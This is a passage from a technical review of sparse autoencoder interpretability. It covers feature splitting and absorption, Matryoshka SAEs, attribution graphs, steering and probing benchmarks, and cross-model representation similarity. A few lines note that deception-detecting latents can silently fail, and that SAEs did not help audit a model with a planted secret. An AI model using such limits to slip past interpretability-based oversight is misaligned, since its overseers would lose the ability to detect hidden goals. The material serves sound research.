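| SAE latent | Verb endings from function words | An absent property from one that another latent covers |
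| Link between latents | Which latents strengthen or weaken which others | Why attention moved information between tokens |

Finer units also miss more of the information in a layer. Copying a layer's activations carries over all the information in them, but changing an SAE's latents can't affect the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. *Language Defaults Before Content* treats this reconstruction error as a limit on what an analysis of latents can establish.

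### When a larger dictionary splits a latent

Feature splitting occurs when several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent from a smaller dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the early work by Bricken and colleagues. A small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, while a larger dictionary had three, for letters, digits and encoded characters within base64.

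A single dictionary can also split a concept across more than one latent. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how dictionaries represent the first letter of a token. One Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma-2-2B had a latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L".

To detect such splits, they trained probes that could use only a few latents and measured each probe's F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of cases it finds. They counted a letter as split if adding one more latent raised the score by more than 0.03. The score rose clearly for L when the probe could use two latents instead of one, but hardly changed for N. Splitting was more common in dictionaries with fewer active latents per token.

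A split into two latents does little harm, since both are easy to find and we can treat them as a pair. A split into many pieces is harder to deal with. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". No latent was active on all twelve, and latents in larger dictionaries tended to be even less general. The researchers often had to group related latents by hand, which took a lot of work and probably lost information.

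### When a specific latent takes over

Absorption is a more serious problem. A general latent stays in the dictionary but does not activate in some cases where it should, because a more specific latent activates instead. Chanin and colleagues found a latent in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B that seemed to detect tokens starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not activate on the token "short", but a latent for the word "short" did.

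The "short" latent also carried the information about the first letter. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But it was about five times as active as the main latent, so it added roughly as much of the S direction to the activation. Setting it to zero made the model much less likely to name S as the first letter. After the researchers removed the S direction from this latent, setting it to zero no longer had much effect.

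Sparsity encourages this arrangement. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" along (1, 0) and "the word short" along (0, 1). The token "sand" has the activation (1, 0), and "short" has (1, 1). A dictionary with these two directions needs two active latents for "short", each with strength 1. If the second direction is (0.71, 0.71) instead, one latent with strength 1.41 can reconstruct "short". The reconstruction is just as good, but the number of active latents falls from 2 to 1 and their total strength from 2 to 1.41. The encoder can keep the S latent inactive on "short" by using the direction (1, −1) for that latent, which gives 1 for "sand" and 0 for "short".

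Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial activations built from four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE merged their directions, as in the example, but still recovered the other two. Real concepts often have this structure. For example, every comma is a punctuation mark.

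To measure absorption in real dictionaries, they looked for tokens the probe correctly identified as starting with a given letter but on which none of the letter's main latents were active. They counted a case as absorption if some other latent contained part of the probe's direction and had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of tokens the probe identified correctly. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser ones. The rate is probably an underestimate, since it excludes cases where several latents together replace the main ones or where a main latent is weakly active.

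An inactive latent is therefore weak evidence that a property is absent. This matters most for latents that researchers might use to detect something dangerous, such as deception. Researchers usually label a latent from the passages where it is most active, so labelling won't reveal cases where the latent should have activated but didn't.

### Do larger dictionaries approach the model's own units?

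Splitting and absorption would matter less if dictionaries settled on a fixed set of latents as they grew. Leask and colleagues tested whether this happens. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing from it) and atomic (none of its units divides into smaller ones).

One way to test completeness is to insert latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. The experiment used eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. If an inserted latent represents something the smaller dictionary lacks, the reconstruction improves. If the smaller dictionary already covers it, the reconstruction contains the same thing twice and gets worse.

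Adding a latent from the larger dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, and to worsen it otherwise. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one that was active on the phrase "make sure". By also swapping overlapping groups of latents for their counterparts, the researchers could move step by step from the smallest dictionary to one with 12,288 latents, and the reconstruction improved on average at each stage. The reconstruction error was still falling at the largest size, so these experiments found no size at which a dictionary is complete.

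Larger dictionaries can combine concepts as well as divide them. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough, but a blue square then activates two of them. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, needs only one active at a time, so a sparsity penalty favours it even though it contains no new information.

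To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary instead of on activations. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 entries and used about four on average to rebuild each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When given only the descriptions of a latent's entries, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

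We would expect the capital E from absorption, since a latent for one word can also carry the direction for its first letter. The other entries are harder to interpret. Einstein's direction could resemble the direction for scientists because the concepts are related, even if the model uses "Einstein" as a single unit. The meta-SAE also left about 45% of the variance in the directions unexplained. However, its entries closely resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size, and it did only slightly worse when the researchers replaced its entries' directions with those of the matching latents. This is better evidence, and it suggests that latents in a large dictionary are often combinations of latents from a small one.

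Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and did not study very large dictionaries, and they leave open whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

### Can one dictionary hold several levels?

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed a way to avoid choosing a single size. Their method, named after Russian nesting dolls, trains one dictionary of 65,536 latents but also requires its first 2,048 latents to rebuild the activation on their own. The same applies to the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. The main part of the loss adds up the errors:

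loss = ‖h − ĥ(2,048)‖² + ‖h − ĥ(6,144)‖² + … + ‖h − ĥ(65,536)‖²

Here ĥ(m) is the reconstruction from the first m latents. The earliest latents have to reconstruct as much as possible with a small dictionary, so they tend to become general, while later ones can specialise.

This penalizes absorption. In the example above, suppose the smallest dictionary contains the S latent but not the one for "short". If the S latent is inactive on "short", the smallest dictionary leaves the whole activation (1, 1) unexplained, with a squared error of 2. If it is active with strength 1, the error is only 1, so training now favors keeping the general latent active.

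Bussmann and colleagues compared the method with an ordinary SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active latents per token in both:

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer. Automatic labels for the latents were about as accurate as for the ordinary SAE.

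They also trained dictionaries on a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary dictionary with 300 latents had one for female words, which was active on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, the matching latent was not active on "Lily" because a separate latent covered that name. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 latents had specific latents for "Lily" and "Sue", but its general latent for female words was still active on both names.

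The reduction in absorption is large, but the rates come from one kind of concept at one layer. Bussmann and colleagues also reported better results on two tests of how cleanly latents separate concepts. Those results are weak evidence now, because Chanin later audited SAE benchmarks and concluded that researchers should not use either test to evaluate SAEs. Researchers still have to choose the five nested sizes. The method makes a poor choice less harmful, but it doesn't identify which levels of detail the model uses.

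### What do links between latents add?

A list of active latents doesn't show how one leads to another. Circuit methods are meant to trace these connections, often with a transcoder instead of an SAE. An SAE reconstructs its own input, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its latents stand in for a step of the computation. Transcoders don't seem to be less accurate than SAEs. In *DifFRACT* (2026), they did as well or slightly better at the same sparsity when applied to the image generator FLUX.1[schnell].

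Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, they also held fixed how much each token attends to earlier tokens. The direct effect of one latent on another is then a simple product:

effect of s on t = strength of s × weight from s to t

Suppose latent s has strength 3 and writes along (0.6, 0.8), and latent t reads the same position with (1, 0). The weight from s to t is the dot product of these vectors, 0.6, so the effect of s on t is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. All the effects on t add up to its input, and t becomes active if this input exceeds its threshold. An attribution graph shows these effects for one prompt. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph had separate paths from "Digital",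 "Analytics" and "Group" to latents for writing D, A and G in the right positions.

These graphs depend on several approximations. When the researchers replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of test prompts. To study a particular prompt, they therefore add back what the transcoder misses as "error nodes", which make the output match the original model's but explain nothing. They also remove the less influential latents to make the graph readable, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explanation.

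Holding attention fixed can hide the most important step. For a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph connected the answer "B" to the letter B in the question, but didn't show how the model identified 1945, the date next to that letter, as correct.

The graph's predictions also become less reliable across more layers. When the researchers changed latents, the predicted effects and the effects in the real model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, and the differences grew substantially over later layers.

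Even the number of steps in a traced computation depends on the tool. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path of seven successive latents for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into latents at the first layer. The shorter version is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it would misdescribe the mechanism if the model strengthens the concept step by step.

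### Decomposing the weights instead

Another approach is to decompose a model's weights instead of its activations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, it is natural to look for them there. Each component of a weight matrix reads one direction and writes another, as *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) explains. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million weights into about 10,000 such components, of which about 205 mattered at each token. One was active on punctuation, spaces and brackets. Their method requires that any combination of the components an input doesn't need can be removed or left in place without changing the output. This discourages splitting one mechanism into, say, ten near-copies and counting only one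 as needed, because leaving the other nine in place would make the result far too large. When the researchers varied the number of available components from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used almost every latent available. The decomposition is approximate, however. With unneeded components partly removed at random, the model predicted text only as well as it had after 27% of its training, and when a long search picked the most damaging removals, its predictions became useless. The method also takes a lot of computation, though Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, extracted just the components for CSS, the code that styles web pages, with about 7% of the computation of a full decomposition.

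### A fact about the model or a choice?

The analyst mostly chooses the level of detail, but the model determines which descriptions at that level are accurate. For example, the model used the S direction on the token "short" even though the dictionary's S latent did not activate. The latent was therefore inaccurate for this token, and an intervention could show the error.

A model can use both a general property and a specific one on the same token, so an accurate description can focus on either. We choose between them when we pick labels, contrasting prompts or a dictionary size. One broad direction may be enough to flag harmful requests, but to find out why a model refuses a harmless chemistry question, we would probably need to separate its representation of chemistry from that of danger.

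The steady number of weight components is the best evidence here for a level of detail that belongs to the model itself. But it comes from small models, and the training objective penalizes components that are needed often. Bushnaq and colleagues aren't confident that this penalty is the best way to measure simplicity, and training with a different one might divide the same weights into a different number of parts.

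## Do finer methods read and steer a model better?

Finer methods don't read or steer a model better in most direct comparisons. A direction built from labelled examples usually detects a known concept better than an SAE latent, and it often steers better too. SAE latents do much better when researchers choose them carefully, although some of the reported improvement probably comes from testing easier concepts.

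### A benchmark of 500 concepts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested about a dozen methods on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers of each. They took their 500 concepts from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope latents. Each concept had 144 training examples, which combined answers GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept with ordinary answers from the Gemma models.

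The detection test used about 72 new texts per concept. Some of those without the concept were hard negatives, which used a related word in a different sense. In the steering test, each method had to work the concept into answers to unrelated instructions. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

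score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero, so a method can't win by ignoring the concept or by repeating it endlessly. These are the averages over both models:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (training a few extra weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
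| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Most of the SAE's deficit in detection came from the choice of latent. Choosing the latent that best separated the training examples raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917. A wrong label hurts only the SAE, because the other methods learn from examples of whatever the label describes, while the SAE uses a latent that the label may not fit. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain part of the result.

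But better detection did not lead to better steering. The latents chosen with training examples steered slightly worse than the others, and the linear probe was among the best methods for detection and the worst for steering. We would expect this if the best vectors for detection and steering differ. The same paper introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one vector for both tasks. It is just as coarse as a difference of means but scored more than twice as high at steering, so how we fit a direction can matter more than its level of detail.

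Counting words was enough to reach an AUC of 0.914, so the detection scores are less impressive than they look. In a harder version of the test, only about 1% of the texts were positive, which is similar to the conditions a monitor for rare events would face. At one layer of the 2B model, this change lowered the F1 score from 0.92 to 0.71 for the difference of means and from 0.77 to 0.28 for the SAE latents.

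### Do latents make better probes?

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations, including ordinary logistic regression and small neural networks. The comparison covered 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. The researchers chose these latents using labelled data, so wrong labels on the latents themselves can't explain the results.

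Adding SAE probes to the available probing methods slightly lowered the average test AUC across 113 tasks in Gemma-2-9B. The researchers had reason to expect an improvement, since a probe should need few examples to find a concept that has its own latent. They picked the best method for each task on validation data and measured its AUC on test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. SAE probes scored best on validation data for 14 of the tasks. An extra option can lower the average test score when it scores best on validation data by luck and displaces a better method.

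On average, SAE probes brought no improvement with as few as two training examples, with classes of very unequal size, or with up to half of the labels flipped at random. Ordinary logistic regression generally did better than SAE probes when both were trained on one kind of text and tested on another, such as a translation or a version with cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

Making the dictionary finer by adding latents also made little difference, though probes improved when more latents were active per token and when each probe could use more of them. This makes sense because the SAE's encoder computes its code from the activation and so can't add information. The SAE can make a property easier to find, but it may also lose some of the information about it.

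SAE probes looked more promising when they combined latents from all the tokens in a text, but Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that this advantage shrank once ordinary probes could also use every token. Some other groups that reported favourable results compared SAE classifiers with a baseline that used only the last token. This may explain the disagreement, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

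### Why later steering results look better

In 2025, Dana Arad and colleagues proposed choosing latents by their effect on the model's output, which they measured with an "output score". Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared this score with a measure of their own. They strengthen one latent and see how much the probabilities of the most likely next tokens change, then keep the latents with the largest changes in either direction. They tested both on SAEs with about 16,000 latents each, using AxBench's scoring:

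| Choice of latents | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in token probabilities | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Choosing latents by either measure helps. The new measure beats the output score by 13–41% in this table, less than the 52.5% average that Wang and colleagues report in their summary. They tried several groups of latents and kept the one that steered best, so some of the gain may be luck.

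Selecting latents also changes what the test measures. AxBench measures how well a method can steer a model towards a given concept. When researchers discard latents that steer badly, they also discard those latents' concepts. The remaining scores show that some latents steer well, but this doesn't help someone who needs a concept whose latent has no effect.

The same study tested whether SAEs with more accurate labels are better for steering, using 90 SAEs with five designs and six levels of sparsity. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.298, so the SAE with more accurate labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was strongest (0.54) among SAEs with about 50 active latents per token and disappeared among those with 520 or more. Label accuracy did not predict how much an SAE would gain from selection (correlation −0.069). Label accuracy alone is therefore not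 enough to choose an SAE for steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels instead. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic, such as "baseball". They measured how well each latent's activity predicted each tag and kept up to 50 of the best matches per site. In Gemma-2-9B, steering with these latents scored about as well on several sites as LoRA had in AxBench, although prompting was still better. In one example, they strengthened a latent for alcohol and asked the model how to say "good evening" in French. The output was "Bonsoir" followed by a warning about excessive drinking, and it scored 1.5 points.

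The way steering strength was chosen probably doesn't explain the better scores. Jørgensen and Hansen chose it separately for each latent and write that AxBench used one strength for all of them, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept in AxBench too. The output score probably doesn't explain the better scores either, since removing it from the selection made little difference. The remaining explanations are the new labels and the choice of latents. The choice matters on its own, since the chosen latents steered better than random ones even with their old labels.

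The new concepts were probably also easier, because prompting scored higher on them than on the old ones. This weakens the comparison with LoRA, whose score comes from AxBench's original concepts. LoRA and the difference of means might also have scored higher on simple tags like "baseball". The better labels still seem to be a real improvement, because the chosen latents came close to prompting on the part of the score that measures only whether the concept appears. But the method did not work well on Llama-3.1-8B, so its success may depend on the model or its dictionary.

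### Steering the output language

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests whether a method can make a model answer in a chosen language. It has 70 open-ended questions in each of 32 languages. The score is the harmonic mean of two percentages, one for answers in the right language and one for their relevance to the question. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Method | Average | Chinese | Japanese | Swahili |
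|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, raw activations | 84.5 | 97.6 | 84.6 | 49.8 |
| Neurons specific to a language | 80.1 | 96.2 | 83.5 | 52.7 |
| Prompt in English | 67.7 | 60.4 | 48.0 | 83.8 |
| Linear probe | 48.6 | 92.3 | 35.5 | 8.4 |
| Difference of means, SAE latents | 42.3 | 85.4 | 10.0 | 6.2 |
| PCA | 15.1 | 12.2 | 14.3 | 2.1 |

Here a coarse direction beat prompting, the reverse of the AxBench result. The prompts were weaker than AxBench's, since they added only a short instruction such as "Respond in German", while AxBench had a language model write a detailed prompt for each concept. In one example, the model answered a Russian question in Russian despite an instruction to use English. Prompting was still clearly better for several less common languages, including Swahili, Georgian and Maltese.

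The gap between 84.5 and 42.3 does not isolate the effect of the SAE. Both methods subtract one language's average from another's, but the choice of layers also differed. The researchers could steer raw activations at any layer but had SAEs for only five, and the best settings used layer 20 for raw activations and layer 25 for the SAE. Lamsiyah and colleagues found that the paper gives two different values for the SAE's best steering strength, 5 and 15.

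They add that the SAE's reconstruction error can't have damaged the activations, because the researchers added it back after each edit. That is correct, but the error could still have weakened the steering vector. With the error restored, the edit is

h′ = h + α · D Δz / ‖Δz‖

where D is the decoder, Δz is the average difference between the two languages' codes, and α is the steering strength. If the SAE consistently misses part of what distinguishes two languages, that part is also missing from D Δz. Suppose the raw activations differ by (3, 4) on average, and the SAE captures only the first coordinate. The steering vector then points along (1, 0) and leaves the second coordinate unchanged. This could easily happen for languages that were rare in the SAE's training data, which *CLaS-Bench* suggests as one possible cause of the gap. The formula also shows that equal values of α need not give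 pushes of equal size, because the length of D Δz / ‖Δz‖ depends on how the latents' directions overlap.

This experiment also did not use the SAE's finer detail, because it simultaneously changed all the latents that differed between the languages. *CLaS-Bench* mentions a 2025 experiment in which Chou and colleagues switched the output language with up to 90% success by changing a single latent. A well-chosen latent may therefore steer better than the whole average.

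### Three methods on one representation

In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) studied PolarBERT, a transformer trained on data from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. The model summarises the light from each event in 256 numbers, and a final stage uses them to estimate the direction the particle came from. The researchers applied principal component analysis, linear probes and an SAE with 1,024 latents to these same numbers. They could compare latents with measured quantities such as brightness, whereas in language models it is hard to check what a latent represents.

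PCA's tenth component combined brightness with the share of the signal that was likely to be noise, while the SAE had separate latents for bright, clean events and for dim, noisy ones. The latent for bright, clean events had an AUC of 0.91, or 0.79 among events that were similar in other respects. Linear probes found more than either method. One predicted whether the model's direction estimate would be inaccurate, with an AUC of 0.925, and others recovered information about an event's shape. No single latent passed the tests for either property, although the SAE explained 99.4% of the variance, so a property can be preserved in the reconstruction without having its own latent.

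The finer division also depended partly on the training run. A latent for bright, clean events passed the tests in three of four runs, but a latent for noisy events passed in only one.

The latents with clear meanings had almost no effect on the direction estimate. Removing the one for bright, clean events changed the average error by 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 for unrelated latents. Another latent was more active on average in brighter events but failed the test for representing brightness. Removing it increased the error by 15 degrees for bright events and 11 degrees for dim ones. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained a new final stage to predict the size of the error, and this stage did depend on the latent for bright, clean events. So whether a model uses a latent can depend on which output we examine.

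### Four claims about a latent

Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four claims that researchers often run together, each of which needs its own kind of test:

| Claim | What it means | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | The SAE found the true underlying structure | Artificial data with known directions |
| Meaning | The latent's description is accurate | New examples, including hard negatives |
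| Mechanism | The model uses the latent in its own computation | Interventions that also check other routes |
| Usefulness | The latent helps with a task | A comparison with strong baselines |

The neutrino latents pass the test of meaning but fail the test of mechanism for the direction estimate. AxBench and the 113 classification tasks measure only usefulness, so a poor score there doesn't prove that a latent's description is wrong. Usefulness also depends on the goal. Steering in *CLaS-Bench* is meant to strengthen language information, but that information is a nuisance in multilingual search, so another group used an SAE to remove it.

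Successful steering doesn't establish a mechanism either. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example in which the activation has three numbers and the model outputs the sum of the second and third. Input A has the activation (2, 0, 1) and input B has (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0. If we copy A's value along the direction (1, 1, 0) into B, B's activation becomes (1, 1, 0) and its output becomes 1, the same as A's. The outputs originally differed only because of the third number, which the edit didn't change, so matching A's output doesn't show that we found the cause of the difference. We read a signal from the first number, which the model ignores, and wrote it into the second, which was zero for both inputs.

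### Where fine detail helps

For a known property, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe to detect it and a direction from raw activations to steer the model. They think an SAE is more worthwhile when one set of latents can help answer many questions, when it allows a more specific edit, or when it reveals something researchers didn't know to look for.

There is some evidence that finer methods allow more specific edits. Kantamneni and colleagues mention an earlier study in which removing SAE latents was better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when labelled data was scarce. They note that this study, like the few other positive results they found, examined only a single case.

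The strongest argument for SAEs is still that they may find properties nobody thought to look for. The benchmarks above can't test this, since each starts from a list of concepts, classes or languages, and there is little direct evidence for it. The neutrino SAE produced latents nobody had asked for, including some that responded to events from one side of the detector, but none passed the researchers' tests. Kantamneni and colleagues first thought SAEs were useful for finding errors and misleading patterns in datasets, then obtained similar results with simpler methods. In the audit of the model with a planted secret, SAEs did not reliably help the investigator either. For now, it seems best to use an SAE to suggest properties, then collect labelled examples of the promising ones and train a probe to check them.

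## Do separately trained models represent the same things?

A direction built for a property in one model can work in another only if the second model also represents that property. Separately trained language models arrange texts in similar ways, but individual latents and attention heads match less reliably. Even if two models hold the same information, neither necessarily uses it.

### Comparing whole layers

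Two models' coordinates don't correspond, so we can't compare their activations number by number. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the relations between inputs instead. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for neural networks. We run the same inputs through both models and put the activations in two tables, X and Y, with one row per input and one column per coordinate. After subtracting each column's average, we compute

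CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. We get the same number by listing the dot products between all pairs of inputs in each model and taking the cosine similarity of the two lists. A score of 1 means that the lists agree up to scale. Swapping or rotating a model's coordinates leaves every dot product unchanged, so it doesn't affect the score, and the two models can have different widths.

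Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to find matching layers in image networks trained from different random starting weights. Early layers were similar even in networks trained on different datasets, but later layers weren't.

CKA mostly reflects the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose two models both store a text's topic, with a standard deviation of 10. Model A also stores whether the text is harmful, with a standard deviation of 1, while model B stores an unrelated property with the same standard deviation. If all these properties are uncorrelated, CKA is 100² / (100² + 1²), or 0.9999. Despite this near-perfect score, model B has no direction that matches model A's direction for harm.

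Wide models also get high scores by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that even unrelated activations have a positive CKA, which grows with the width relative to the number of inputs. If two models' activations were independent random numbers, with d coordinates and n inputs, their CKA would be about d / (n + d), or 0.8 for 4,096 coordinates and 1,024 inputs. The effect should be smaller for real activations, which vary mostly along a few directions, but raw scores from models of different widths are still hard to compare.

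### Are models converging?

In 2024 Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on one shared statistical model of reality as they improve, whatever kind of data they learn from. For their best-known evidence, they compared language models with image models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. CKA showed only a weak trend, so they used a measure based on nearest neighbours. For each captioned image, they found the 10 most similar images according to the image model and the 10 most similar captions according to the language model. The overlap is the fraction of items that appear in both lists, so two shared items give an overlap of 0.2. The average overlap was higher for more capable language models.

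Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with a correction for chance. They shuffled the captions among the images many times, found the score that only 5% of the shuffled versions exceeded, and rescaled the real score so that this threshold became zero. A raw score of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes (0.85 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.25. Researchers often report the best score over all pairs of layers, which favours deep models because they have more pairs to choose from. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeated that search on every shuffled version. After correction, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

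Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even this agreement is coarse. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the collection, so a "neighbour" may share only a broad category with the item. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap between the image model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable when they counted the nearest 1% of the larger collection as neighbours. For example, both models may group cars together, but the image model's closest match may be a car in the same pose, and the language model's may be a caption naming the same make.

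Among more recent language models, overlap with image models no longer rose along the original trend as performance on reasoning benchmarks improved.

The two sets of results are compatible, and I expect both to hold up. They differ mainly in how narrow a neighbourhood must be to count as local.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare, since neighbour overlap uses only which items are neighbours, while CKA uses the strength of every similarity. The theory is also unsettled. In October 2026 Balestriero and LeCun published a proof of the hypothesis for one family of training methods, and *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) disputes a proof of this kind.

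Most of this dispute is about whether image models and text models have similar representations. The representations of two language models are much more alike. Koepke and colleagues found that pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. They also gave six language models long captions of images from the same category, such as one breed of dog, and measured the distances between captions in each model. The rank correlation of these distances between models was 0.94 to 0.98, even across model families.

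Some of this similarity is already present in the vectors that models assign to single tokens. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) computed the cosine similarities among 20,000 tokens in each model and correlated the results between models. The correlations were high within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families but low within Gemma 2. Some Llama 3 models have separate vectors for reading and producing a token, and in those models the correlations were high only for the vectors for producing tokens. Each comparison was between models with the same tokenizer and probably much of the same training data.

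### Do single neurons recur?

Neurons are easier to match across models than coordinates of the residual stream. Each neuron in an MLP applies its nonlinear function to a single number, so we can reorder the neurons without changing what the network computes, but we generally can't rotate them. Two models could therefore have the same neuron at different positions.

Researchers have found neurons that respond to similar things in separately trained models. In 2023 Dravid and colleagues described "Rosetta neurons", which respond to similar visual concepts in image models with different designs and training data. In 2024 Gurnee and colleagues reported such neurons in language models and called them "universal neurons". Because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, later work has mostly compared SAE latents.

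### Two dictionaries for one model

Before comparing latents between models, we need to know how many recur when the model stays the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, separately for the encoder and the decoder. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

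Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and used a looser rule, which required only a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 somewhere in the other dictionary:

| Study | Activations | Latents | Share that recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | MLP in Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | MLP in Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
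| Gerasimov and colleagues | Residual stream in GPT-2 | 16,384 | about 75% |

The looser rule probably explains only part of the gap. Smaller dictionaries also overlapped more in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, as did those trained for longer or with an L1 penalty instead of TopK. Training more dictionaries reduced the share of unmatched latents slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's latents still had no counterpart in any of the others.

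Some of the latents that didn't recur had accurate labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 on new text. A single dictionary can therefore miss a pattern that another run would have found.

The latents that recur seem to matter more. Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. Stable latents were active more than twice as often as unstable ones. Their labels more often described phrases or meanings, while labels for unstable latents often described fragments of words. Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

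As a group, unstable latents occupy much the same part of the activation space in every run, but each dictionary divides it differently. For example, one dictionary might describe a three-dimensional space with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another with (0.67, 0.67, −0.33), (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67) and (0.67, −0.33, 0.67). Both can represent every point in the space, yet no direction in one has a similarity of 0.7 or more with any direction in the other. So a dictionary can lack a particular latent and still represent the same information.

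### Matching latents between models

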